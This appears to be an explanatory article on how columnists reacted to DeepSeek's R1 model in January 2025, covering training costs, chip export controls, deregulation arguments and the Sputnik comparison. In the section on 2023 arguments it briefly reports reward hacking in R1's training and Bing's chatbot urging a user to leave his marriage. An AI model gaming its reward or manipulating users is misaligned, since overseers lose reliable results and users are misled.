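# How opinion writers responded to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025

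## What DeepSeek released and what columnists had been arguing about

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng started it in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) that came close to the best American systems in mathematics and programming and cost users far less. By the end of the month, columnists and editorial boards had responded, mostly by writing about the contest between the United States and China, American limits on chip sales, and the strength of Silicon Valley. Fewer wrote about whether people could keep such systems under control or whether development should pause, although opinion writers had discussed both questions less than two years earlier.

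### From V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

R1 grew out of V3, a general-purpose language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's engineers built V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). DeepSeek claimed that V3's results were comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time. A preview of R1 had already gone online in November, with a limit of 50 messages a day. DeepSeek released the full version of R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025).

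The phone app had come out ten days earlier, on 10 January. It passed OpenAI's ChatGPT as the top free app in the American App Store on Monday 27 January, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Economy Middle East dates the change to Sunday 26 January and puts the app in 31st place a couple of days before that. More than 80 per cent of its downloads had come in the preceding week. Reuters described the app as running on V3. Users who wanted R1 had to switch on a mode called DeepThink, so the download figures measure interest in DeepSeek generally rather than in the new model.

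Investors sold technology shares that Monday. Nvidia, whose chips DeepSeek and its American rivals use to train their models, lost 17 per cent of its value, or almost $600 billion, which NBC DFW called the biggest drop ever for an American company. The loss was about a fifth of what Nvidia had gained over the previous three years, based on figures in Fortune (2025). Broadcom fell by more than 19 per cent, and the American-listed shares of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell by more than 15 per cent. The cost figure for V3 had been public since December and R1 had been out for a week, so sudden attention probably explains the timing of the fall better than anything DeepSeek disclosed that day.

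Reuters thought R1 had also undermined Washington's export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The United States first imposed them in October 2022 and has revised them since. They are based on the idea that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes many such chips, so a country that cannot buy them should fall behind. A Chinese model that had nearly caught up looked like a counterexample.

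### What was new about R1

DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI was already selling a reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) added a published account of a fairly simple way to make one.

The engineers started from the base version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model attempted each problem sixteen times, and each attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their assigned places. Training then made the attempts that scored above the average of the sixteen more likely and those below it less likely. This first version, R1-Zero, had no human-written solutions to imitate, but its accuracy on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during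 training, and its answers grew longer. During one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

DeepSeek advertised R1 as on par with OpenAI's o1. That held in mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a competition and o1 scored 79.2. In competitive programming, o1 had a slightly higher rating. On a test of obscure factual questions, o1 was well ahead, with 47.0 per cent correct to R1's 30.1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because its staff had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

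The most visible novelty for ordinary users was that DeepSeek's model showed its reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article about the November preview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified this as the difference from o1, which hid its reasoning steps.

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on their own machines. It chose the MIT License, which also permits changes and commercial use. DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", which is somewhat overstated because the company did not put its training data under an open licence. Once other people have copies of the weights, neither the company nor a government can recall them.

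DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its engineers collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that their own model had generated, and used these to retrain small models from two existing families, Qwen and Llama. The company said that the two largest matched o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model. Its licence terms let anyone else do the same with R1's outputs. (DeepSeek had used the technique in the other direction too: an R1-series model supplied some of the material for the last stage of V3's training.)

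R1 was also much cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. Companies that use a model through its maker's servers pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, less than a twenty-fifth as much in both cases. These selling prices do not show what it cost DeepSeek to run the model, let alone to make it.

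### What the $5.6 million covers

The training-cost figure that did most to make R1 famous was for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip-hours used to train V3, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The last row of the table below gives the same calculation for the additional training that turned V3's base model into R1. That row comes from a version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* that the company revised after the release.

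| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1, all further stages | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $5.6 million figure is therefore an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the computers for one successful training run. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The calculation also does not include wages or the purchase of chips. The chips were a considerable expense. Liang reportedly acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the American restrictions came in, and DeepSeek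 used A100s for the preliminary experiments on R1.

None of this makes the number false. To judge how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3, a reader can fairly compare it with the computing cost of another company's final training run. It is not comparable to a company's whole budget, or to the $500 billion of Stargate, the American investment project that had been in the news the week before. Even with the later stages added, for a total of just under $5.9 million, it is not the amount a newcomer would need to build R1 from nothing, as many readers assumed.

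### What opinion writers had argued in 2023

The older argument on the opinion pages was about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. DeepSeek ran into a mild case. For part of R1's training, the engineers used a second model to score how helpful the answers were. The scores kept rising while performance on programming problems got worse, because the training rewarded whatever the second model scored highly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the result as misalignment. The engineers could see this problem on a chart, but the fear in 2023 was that the same gap between what people want and what they train for would appear in systems so capable that nobody could correct the error in time.

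Kevin Roose brought that fear to a wide audience in February 2023, when he described in the New York Times a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. It produced fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his marriage. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", though the letter offers no method of verification. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to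 write shared safety rules.

The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale. The letter is dated 22 March, though it seems to have reached the public about a week later. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

Some of the first responses complained that the letter was too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an op-ed for TIME on 29 March, wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Yudkowsky leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on the alignment problem since 2001. Peggy Noonan, in *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, her Wall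 Street Journal column that same week, also wanted more. She called for a pause of a few years and a "World Congress" to discuss what to do with it. She mentioned that the machines might escape control, but most of her column is about the people building them. She wrote that Meta and Google had spent years abusing their users' data and putting profit ahead of preventing harm, and she did not want the same men writing the moral rules for AI. Her argument is about who should hold power, and it would apply even if the technical problem of misalignment turned out to be easy.

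By contrast, Ronald Bailey (2023) argued in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason on 30 March, that the pause was a bad idea and would not work anyway. He said people advance by trial and error and would do so with AI too. This is a reasonable account of most technologies, but it assumes that the errors are survivable, which Yudkowsky denied.

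Both the letter and Noonan's column speak of a race, and in both the runners are companies. China appears in neither.

The second document of that spring was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It asked for no particular policy, which may be why people who would never have agreed to a pause could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and professors from Chinese universities. No leader of Meta had signed. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former statesmen and public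 figures, issued another open letter, which named "ungoverned AI" as a threat alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons and drew fewer than 3,000 signatures.

Many who responded to the statement thought it focused on the wrong danger. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, granted that extinction risk "went mainstream" that year, with mentions by Downing Street and the White House, but held that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine drew attention away from present problems and helped the leading developers by stifling competition, according to the summary in IAPP's *Op-ed*.

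Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, objected on different grounds. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, his Bloomberg column in the week of the statement, he predicted that it would meet with more backlash than agreement. He did not believe that AI was on course to cause extinction, but his main point does not depend on that. In a passage he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Where the AI extinction warning goes wrong* (2023), he argued that the more people use the word "extinction", the more likely AI is to become a matter for the national security establishment, whose priority is to defeat foreign rivals.

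## The case for going faster

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a foreign rival, got Washington's attention without the talk of extinction that Cowen had warned against. On the Monday that Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", Fortune reported. Many opinion writers agreed that the United States should speed up but disagreed about what had been slowing it down. Some blamed government rules, others blamed a lack of investment, and at least one writer on the left blamed fifty years of faith in free markets.

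### Fewer rules

The rule these writers complained about most was an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1, so the repeal cannot have been a response to the model. Trump's supporters argued that R1 had proved him right. R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment* quotes David Sacks, the investor in charge of AI policy at the White House, as saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

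The Wall Street Journal's editorial board made the same argument in *The DeepSeek AI Freakout* (2025). The order would have required companies developing models that posed a "serious risk" to security or public health to notify regulators when they trained them and to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The board thought this gave government far too much control. It argued that the public can review and test open-source models for itself, that officials could never oversee thousands of models, and that more regulation would slow American companies down.

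The board drew two more lessons from DeepSeek being a start-up. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also began as start-ups, so it warned Americans not to imitate Chinese industrial policy. A bipartisan Senate report had asked for $32 billion a year in "emergency" spending on non-defence AI, which the board called a waste of money. It also told Republicans to rethink their "antitrust obsessions", arguing that DeepSeek showed a small company could compete with much larger ones.

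The antitrust lesson is the weaker of the two. DeepSeek grew up in China, so its success is little evidence of whether a small company could do the same in California. By contrast, David Dayen of the American Prospect, quoted in The Flip Side's roundup of left and right opinion, concluded that China had let competition decide which technology companies succeed, and that a lack of competition at home might explain America's "meager results". *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge*, an article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that DeepSeek's progress undercut the largest American companies' years-long claim that the government must protect them from competition if the country was to stay ahead.

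Alex Rampell, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took the argument against rules furthest. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, written for the online publication The Free Press, Rampell (2025) accused the Biden administration of trying to cap the computing power used in training and to bar open source as a security threat, all to the benefit of the biggest companies. Officials had feared that China would copy American open models, but American companies were now hurrying to copy a Chinese one. Rampell saw DeepSeek as a gift because this embarrassment might bring policy back in line with reality. He wanted open innovation and light regulation.

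Rampell's firm has an interest here because it invests in start-ups, and he looks forward to an "explosion of AI applications" that run on cheap models made by others. He also overstates what the order did. According to the Journal, it required notice and test results, which is much less restrictive than a cap on computing. It did not bar open weights either, since Meta kept publishing its own while the order was in force.

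Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made a better-founded version of the complaint. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, published by the national security site Lawfare, Ball (2025) defended the export controls and saw Washington's suspicion of open weights as part of the American weakness. In 2024 the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models, nearly made it into the annual defence bill. Ball granted that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, but he thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks until models could do something truly dangerous, such as carry out a large autonomous cyberattack. He thought neither o1 nor R1 was capable of that yet.

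State law troubled Ball more. Analysts expected as many as a thousand AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. At least a dozen states were debating bills on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems, and the Texas version would have created a central AI regulator with the power to write binding rules. Ball feared a patchwork of vague state laws.

Ball wanted government to do more than stay out of the way. He wrote that many observers expected systems able to outthink humans to arrive soon, and that R1 heralded an era of "less control". He wanted the United States to lead in answering the questions this raised, and thought the states would answer them badly if the federal government did nothing.

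Ben Shapiro used the strongest language but had the narrowest complaint. In Townhall's *The Chinese Sputnik* (2025), he declared it "time for America to unshackle its innovators". The only constraint he went on to name was Trump's own plan for tariffs on foreign-made chips, which would raise American companies' costs. That is a good argument for going faster, but it is unrelated to AI safety.

### More money

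Geoffrey Cain (2025), in *DeepSeek Is a Wake-Up Call. Is America Listening?*, also writing for The Free Press, was much less cheerful about R1 than Rampell. Cain, who has written books on surveillance in China and on Samsung, thought that DeepSeek had put advanced AI within reach of anyone with modest resources and that a period of "dangerous instability" could follow. In his view the company had also destroyed American assumptions about supremacy in AI. (He also gave $6 million as the cost of building R1, although DeepSeek's figure was for V3.)

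Some writers responded to the same shock by calling for more investment. A contributor to The Hill, a Washington newspaper, put investment in AI infrastructure and research first. In testimony to the House science committee later in the year, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended action on research, energy and talent. Fist pointed out that people had used DeepSeek's chatbot more than 800 million times in March. DeepSeek was well behind ChatGPT, which had 5 billion uses that month, but it was giving away a model close to the frontier.

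R1 made news by being cheap, which makes it awkward to cite as a reason to spend more. David Wallace-Wells of the New York Times, also quoted in The Flip Side, thought R1 called into question the whole American habit of building ever larger data centres, including the Stargate project.

Rampell answered this with the Jevons effect. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* recounts the economist William Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's demand for coal. Each engine needed less coal, but people found so many new uses for engines that the total went up. Cheaper AI could increase the demand for computing in the same way. If the computing per use fell to about a twenty-fifth, as R1's price did relative to o1's, use would have to grow more than twenty-five-fold before total demand rose. That could easily happen with a technology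 this new, but Rampell offers only historical parallels and no estimate.

### A state-built industrial system

Corbin Trent, a former factory owner and former communications director for the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, thought both deregulation and one-off spending missed the point. *Why DeepSeek's Surprise Breakthrough Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise* (Trent, 2025), published in The Nation, argued that China had spent decades linking research to manufacturing under national goals. By his figures, China made 62 per cent of the world's electric vehicles and controlled 77 per cent of the production of their batteries. He said America had invented this approach, with the transcontinental railroad, rural electrification and the Apollo programme, then abandoned it for the free-market doctrines of Milton Friedman and Ronald Reagan. He called for a national strategy to rebuild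 industry, with public spending tied to measurable results.

Trent may be right about batteries, but DeepSeek is the worst example on his list, because a hedge fund paid for it. Beijing does have an AI plan, published in 2017, that aims for world leadership by 2030, and Chinese national and local governments have set aside tens of billions of dollars for chipmaking. The think tank CSIS suspected more direct government involvement. Its analysis, *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, notes that three other Chinese laboratories announced rival models shortly before the Lunar New Year, and treats the timing as probably orchestrated. Even coordinated announcements wouldn't show that the state planned R1 or paid for it. Trent's contrast between DeepSeek's $5.6 million and Meta's "tens of billions" also compares one training run with a company's wider spending.

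No government could take all of this advice at once. The Journal's board called the Senate proposal a waste of money, but Trent and the contributor to The Hill wanted that kind of public investment. Rampell recommended light regulation, which Trent considered the fantasy that has guided every administration since the 1970s. Rampell was also delighted that the weights were free to all, while Cain was alarmed that advanced AI had become so easy to obtain.

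They also disagree about China. Rampell reports that the number of new start-ups there fell from 51,302 in 2018 to around 260 by 2024, and he blames overregulation under Xi Jinping. Trent sees "a system that works". The Journal's board credits entrepreneurs. One model from one company is far too little evidence to settle which of them is right. Each conclusion matches what its author would probably have said about the American economy a month earlier.

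### The Sputnik comparison

On Sunday 26 January Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Rampell's firm, posted a single sentence calling R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported it for Fortune the next morning, before the American markets opened. An op-ed in The Hill had already used the phrase about DeepSeek, apparently before Trump took office, since it advises "the incoming administration". But Andreessen's post came just before the crash, and the phrase soon spread widely.

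In *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok lists what the United States did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Funding for the National Science Foundation tripled within a year. The National Defense Education Act created loans for students of engineering and foreign languages. In 1958 the government set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and NASA's budget later climbed to nearly 5 per cent of all federal spending. Over the same period, tariffs continued to fall and immigration rules loosened.

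Most of that is public spending. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously as a guide to policy should therefore largely agree with Trent, who cites Apollo himself, or with the contributor to The Hill who called the response to Sputnik a "blueprint". The comparison is an odd choice for an opponent of big government. Rampell opens his article with the "expensive crash program" that Washington launched after 1957 and closes it by asking for low regulatory burdens, without explaining how the first leads to the second. Andreessen's post was so short that readers could read any policy into it.

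The New York Sun's editorial *DeepSeek* argues that the United States urgently needs to reappraise its trade with China. It points out that America had almost no trade with the Soviet Union in 1957 and so had nothing to lose by confronting it. China, by contrast, ran a record trade surplus of $1 trillion in 2024 and had long required foreign companies to share their technology with local partners. Shapiro draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He thinks America won the economic contest through its network of trading partners and should be careful not to threaten Taiwan with tariffs. The two positions are compatible, because a country can trade less with a rival and more with its friends.

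Tabarrok asked why the American response had been so unlike the response to Sputnik in 1957. By then, Trump had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 56 per cent, and tariffs were at their highest since the Great Depression. "We appear to be folding," Tabarrok wrote. He allowed that the big technology companies' research spending, now above $200 billion a year, might offset some of the public cuts.

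Some writers rejected the Sputnik comparison. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts took a Sputnik moment to mean that a rival had overtaken the United States. By that test he was right that R1 did not qualify, because it matched o1 in mathematics and trailed it elsewhere. Roberts also expected Western companies to adopt DeepSeek's published techniques and run them on more and better chips. He thought a real Sputnik moment could come in two ways. China might use cheap AI across its economy so much more thoroughly that Americans slowly realised they had backed the wrong approach. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as designs inspired by the brain, while American companies focused on making language models bigger.

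Kenan Malik (2025), in his Observer column *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the phrase "Sputnik moment" reflected "American neuroses" more than it described DeepSeek. He argued that R1 changed the economics but was not a technical advance on existing models. He also argued that if an American university had produced it, people would have praised it and there would have been no "global tumult", which I suspect is only half right.

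A cheap model from Stanford would also have frightened Nvidia's shareholders, because the threat to chip sales came from the model's low cost and had little to do with who made it.

Zeynep Tufekci made the most damaging objection to the case for going faster, arguing that there is nothing to win. In her New York Times column, *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, she called the Sputnik label "incorrect" because, she argued, America cannot regain its dominance. After 1957 it could catch up with the Soviet Union and pass it, but the technology, data and expertise behind AI are already spread around the world, and some models fit on a USB stick.

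Ball's article contains a reply, though he wrote it with the export controls in mind. He argued that the benefit of AI comes from running a model for millions or billions of people, which takes an enormous number of chips no matter how freely the weights circulate. If he is right, a country can still hold a lasting lead in data centres and in putting AI to use. This would resemble the first of Roberts's two scenarios, and rules about testing new models would have only a modest effect on that lead.

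### Zakaria's two lessons and two questions

Fareed Zakaria thought the Sputnik comparison was too weak. His Washington Post column, *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, called the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal". Few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that had excelled cheaply in what he considered the most important technology of the future. The rest of his argument, which he also made on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025), is not a call for speed, though the headline and opening might suggest one.

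His first lesson was that open systems will probably outperform closed ones over time, because outsiders can study and improve them. As evidence, he said DeepSeek had used Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen to train its model. This is slightly inaccurate, since DeepSeek used those two families for the smaller distilled models and built R1 itself on V3. His second lesson was that constraints can help, as engineers with second-rate chips had found creative ways around their limits. On the same programme, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman agreed that there was something to learn from this but doubted that anyone should choose to run a race with weights tied to their ankles.

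Zakaria thought American export controls might keep China a year behind at best, and perhaps only several months. He expected them to provoke Chinese retaliation over key materials and to spare American companies from competing with the best. He suggested that Tesla might not innovate as hard without its strongest Chinese rival. His greatest worry was an AI arms race with "absolutely no guardrails" that extended to nuclear weapons. Like the Journal's board, he accepted that China was close, and this made him want more restraint.

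### Had safety rules slowed American laboratories?

Tom Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted on 31 January that some people would seize on DeepSeek as a "rationale for eliminating domestic oversight" and for letting the big technology companies grow more powerful. His point about oversight describes the Journal's editorial and Rampell's article fairly well, but his point about big companies is unfair to Rampell, who complained that the rules favoured the biggest companies.

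None of these writers showed that the safety rules were slowing American laboratories down, which they needed to do to argue that the rules should be removed because China was close. Sacks said that Biden's order had hamstrung companies and Rampell said that it had limited America's lead, but neither named a model that the order had delayed. The Journal's board described what the order required but did not estimate the cost of compliance. The laws and bills that worried Ball could not have held anyone back before R1, because none of them was in force. Colorado's law was due to take effect in 2026, the Texas bill dated from December 2024, and the ENFORCE Act had failed.

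The limited evidence points mildly the other way. OpenAI released o1 and announced its successor, o3, while Biden's order was in force. Perhaps both would have appeared sooner without it, but nobody made that case. China also fits the deregulators' argument poorly. Rampell himself describes it as the more heavily regulated country, and DeepSeek's chatbot will not discuss Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. The comparison is rough, because Chinese controls on political speech are very different from American safety tests, but if regulation were decisive, DeepSeek should not have come so close to its American rivals.

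The board's proposed substitute for government testing also has gaps. The public can examine an open model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their leading models closed, and the government most needed information from those companies. Public testing also comes later. The order asked for notice while a company was still training a model, but the public can test open weights only after their release, when nobody can take them back.

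The deregulators have a stronger argument, which is that any delay matters more when the lead is short. A country that is five years ahead loses little by spending three months on testing. If the lead is only several months, as Zakaria thought it might be, the same three months could use up most of it. This reasoning is sound, and it would be a strong objection to a rule that really did take three months. But a company could notify regulators and send them a copy of test results it already has in far less time. Whether the argument also rules out a deliberate pause is a separate question.

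Ball's worry about state laws is the most convincing, because it concerns future costs and he could cite the governor who signed one of those laws. In his signing statement, Jared Polis of Colorado complained of the law's "complex compliance regime" and hoped that legislators would improve it before it took effect. His complaint is a good reason to write a simpler law or a single federal one, but a much weaker reason to have no safety rules at all, especially since the Colorado law is about discrimination.

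## The case for tighter chip controls

Export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead by slowing China down, and R1 divided opinion on whether they were working. In his contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (2025), the China specialist Rush Doshi sorted commentators into "hypers" and "downplayers". The hypers thought DeepSeek had got round the controls or innovated past them, and that the controls were therefore a mistake. The downplayers suspected it of using chips it could not admit to having, and expected computing power to matter even more in future. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken the controls and that the facts, once known, might support strengthening them.

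Dario Amodei made the fullest case for tighter chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay he published on 29 January. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial reason to play down R1 and to want its maker short of chips. He also knew what an American frontier model costs to train, although he disclosed it only roughly. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, so the excitement over R1 did not prompt his view.

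### Why cheaper training may not mean fewer chips

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the pattern that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important programming tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. New ideas and better hardware reduce the cost of reaching each level. After an advance that doubles efficiency, a $5 million model solves 40 per cent of the tasks.

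Amodei argues that companies spend the other $5 million too, because a more capable model is worth far more to them than the saving. In his example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so doubling efficiency adds about six, and the old $10 million budget now reaches about 46 per cent. Rampell made a similar argument from the Jevons effect, but about how much people use AI rather than how much companies spend to make it.

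Later estimates partly support him. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. It estimates that GPT-5 took only about three times as much as GPT-4. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn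 a temporary lead into a lasting one. He did not expect Chinese chips to rival American ones soon, so he concluded that well-enforced controls would determine which outcome occurred.

The last step is the weakest, and Amodei calls a lasting lead only a possibility. One objection in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, is that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. A reply in the same discussion is that the thieves would probably lack enough chips to run them at scale. This supports Amodei's case, because the controls would then be useful even after the weights had leaked.

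404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected to the choice he offered. It pointed out that American companies were building military AI as well, citing OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, and asked why nobody could imagine a world that chose not to weaponise these systems. Amodei's essay has no answer to this. (Other writers thought that parity between the two countries might favour a truce.)

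Amodei also doesn't mention misalignment in the essay. He explained how the controls relate to it in February, in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, but that neither country could spare the time if they were level. He admitted that this might not work. Still, he saw the controls partly as a safety policy, which readers could not have learned from the essay that drew the attention.

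### Was DeepSeek's low cost on trend?

Amodei tried to show by arithmetic that DeepSeek had not made the extraordinary advance on which the hype depended. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the American models he compared with DeepSeek's V3, were up to a year old, so a new model of the same quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 was worse by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, which means that an American company could have matched it for half the original budget. Together, the two factors make the expected cost six or eight times lower. Amodei used eight and concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models.

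Amodei would not say exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost to train, only that it was a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's V3, at $5.6 million, would be on trend if it were eight times cheaper than Sonnet, which would put Sonnet's cost at about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper and fell short of the trend, but if Sonnet cost $60 million, V3 was nearly eleven times cheaper and beat it. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was on trend "at best", but nobody outside Anthropic could check this without knowing Sonnet's cost more precisely.

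The fourfold figure holds up fairly well. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, reports that better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, and that hardware performance for the same money doubles every two years. Together, these make exactly a fourfold gain each year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) reports that the cost of training a GPT-4-scale model has fallen tenfold since GPT-4's release, or about 3.5-fold a year. But its range for algorithms alone is wide, with efficiency doubling every 5 to 14 months. Amodei's own team had estimated only 1.68-fold a year in 2020, but that figure left out hardware, and he thought progress had sped up since.

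The factor of two is much harder to check. DeepSeek claimed that V3 was comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Amodei said that Sonnet remained far better at real-world programming and that a factor of two was generous to V3. If DeepSeek was right, the expected saving shrinks to three- or fourfold and V3 looks better than normal progress. So the calculation depends on a competitor's judgment of his own product. It still refutes the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because "a few" tens of millions is far below a billion on any plausible reading.

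Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money. That gap is between training dates. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it. V3 came out only six months after Sonnet.

He considered R1 much less interesting than V3, since it mostly repeated what OpenAI had done with o1 and was probably very cheap to add. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000, which supported his guess about the cost. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it strange that he never mentioned R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason without human examples. The participant quoted the ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known reasoning test, as saying that R1-Zero was more significant than R1.

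Finally, Amodei pointed to DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he valued at about $1 billion. That is around 180 times the famous training cost. He guessed that the stock was within a factor of two or three of what the main American companies had. The chip count came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek never confirmed it. If it is right, DeepSeek had many chips, so R1 is weak evidence that a company can reach the frontier without many.

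### What the allies of the controls wanted to change

Bloomberg's editorial board took the same side the next day. *DeepSeek’s AI Triumph Shouldn’t Deep-Six Chip Curbs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) called the new models "a genuine accomplishment" but said they were no reason to lift the restrictions. The White House was then reviewing the "diffusion framework", rules from the last days of the Biden administration that limited which countries could buy the best chips, and how many.

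RAND complained more specifically that Washington had written the early rules badly and fixed them slowly. The rules of October 2022 covered Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly but, according to Lin and Heim, matches the H100 in performance. The Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Without those chips, Lin and Heim argued, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

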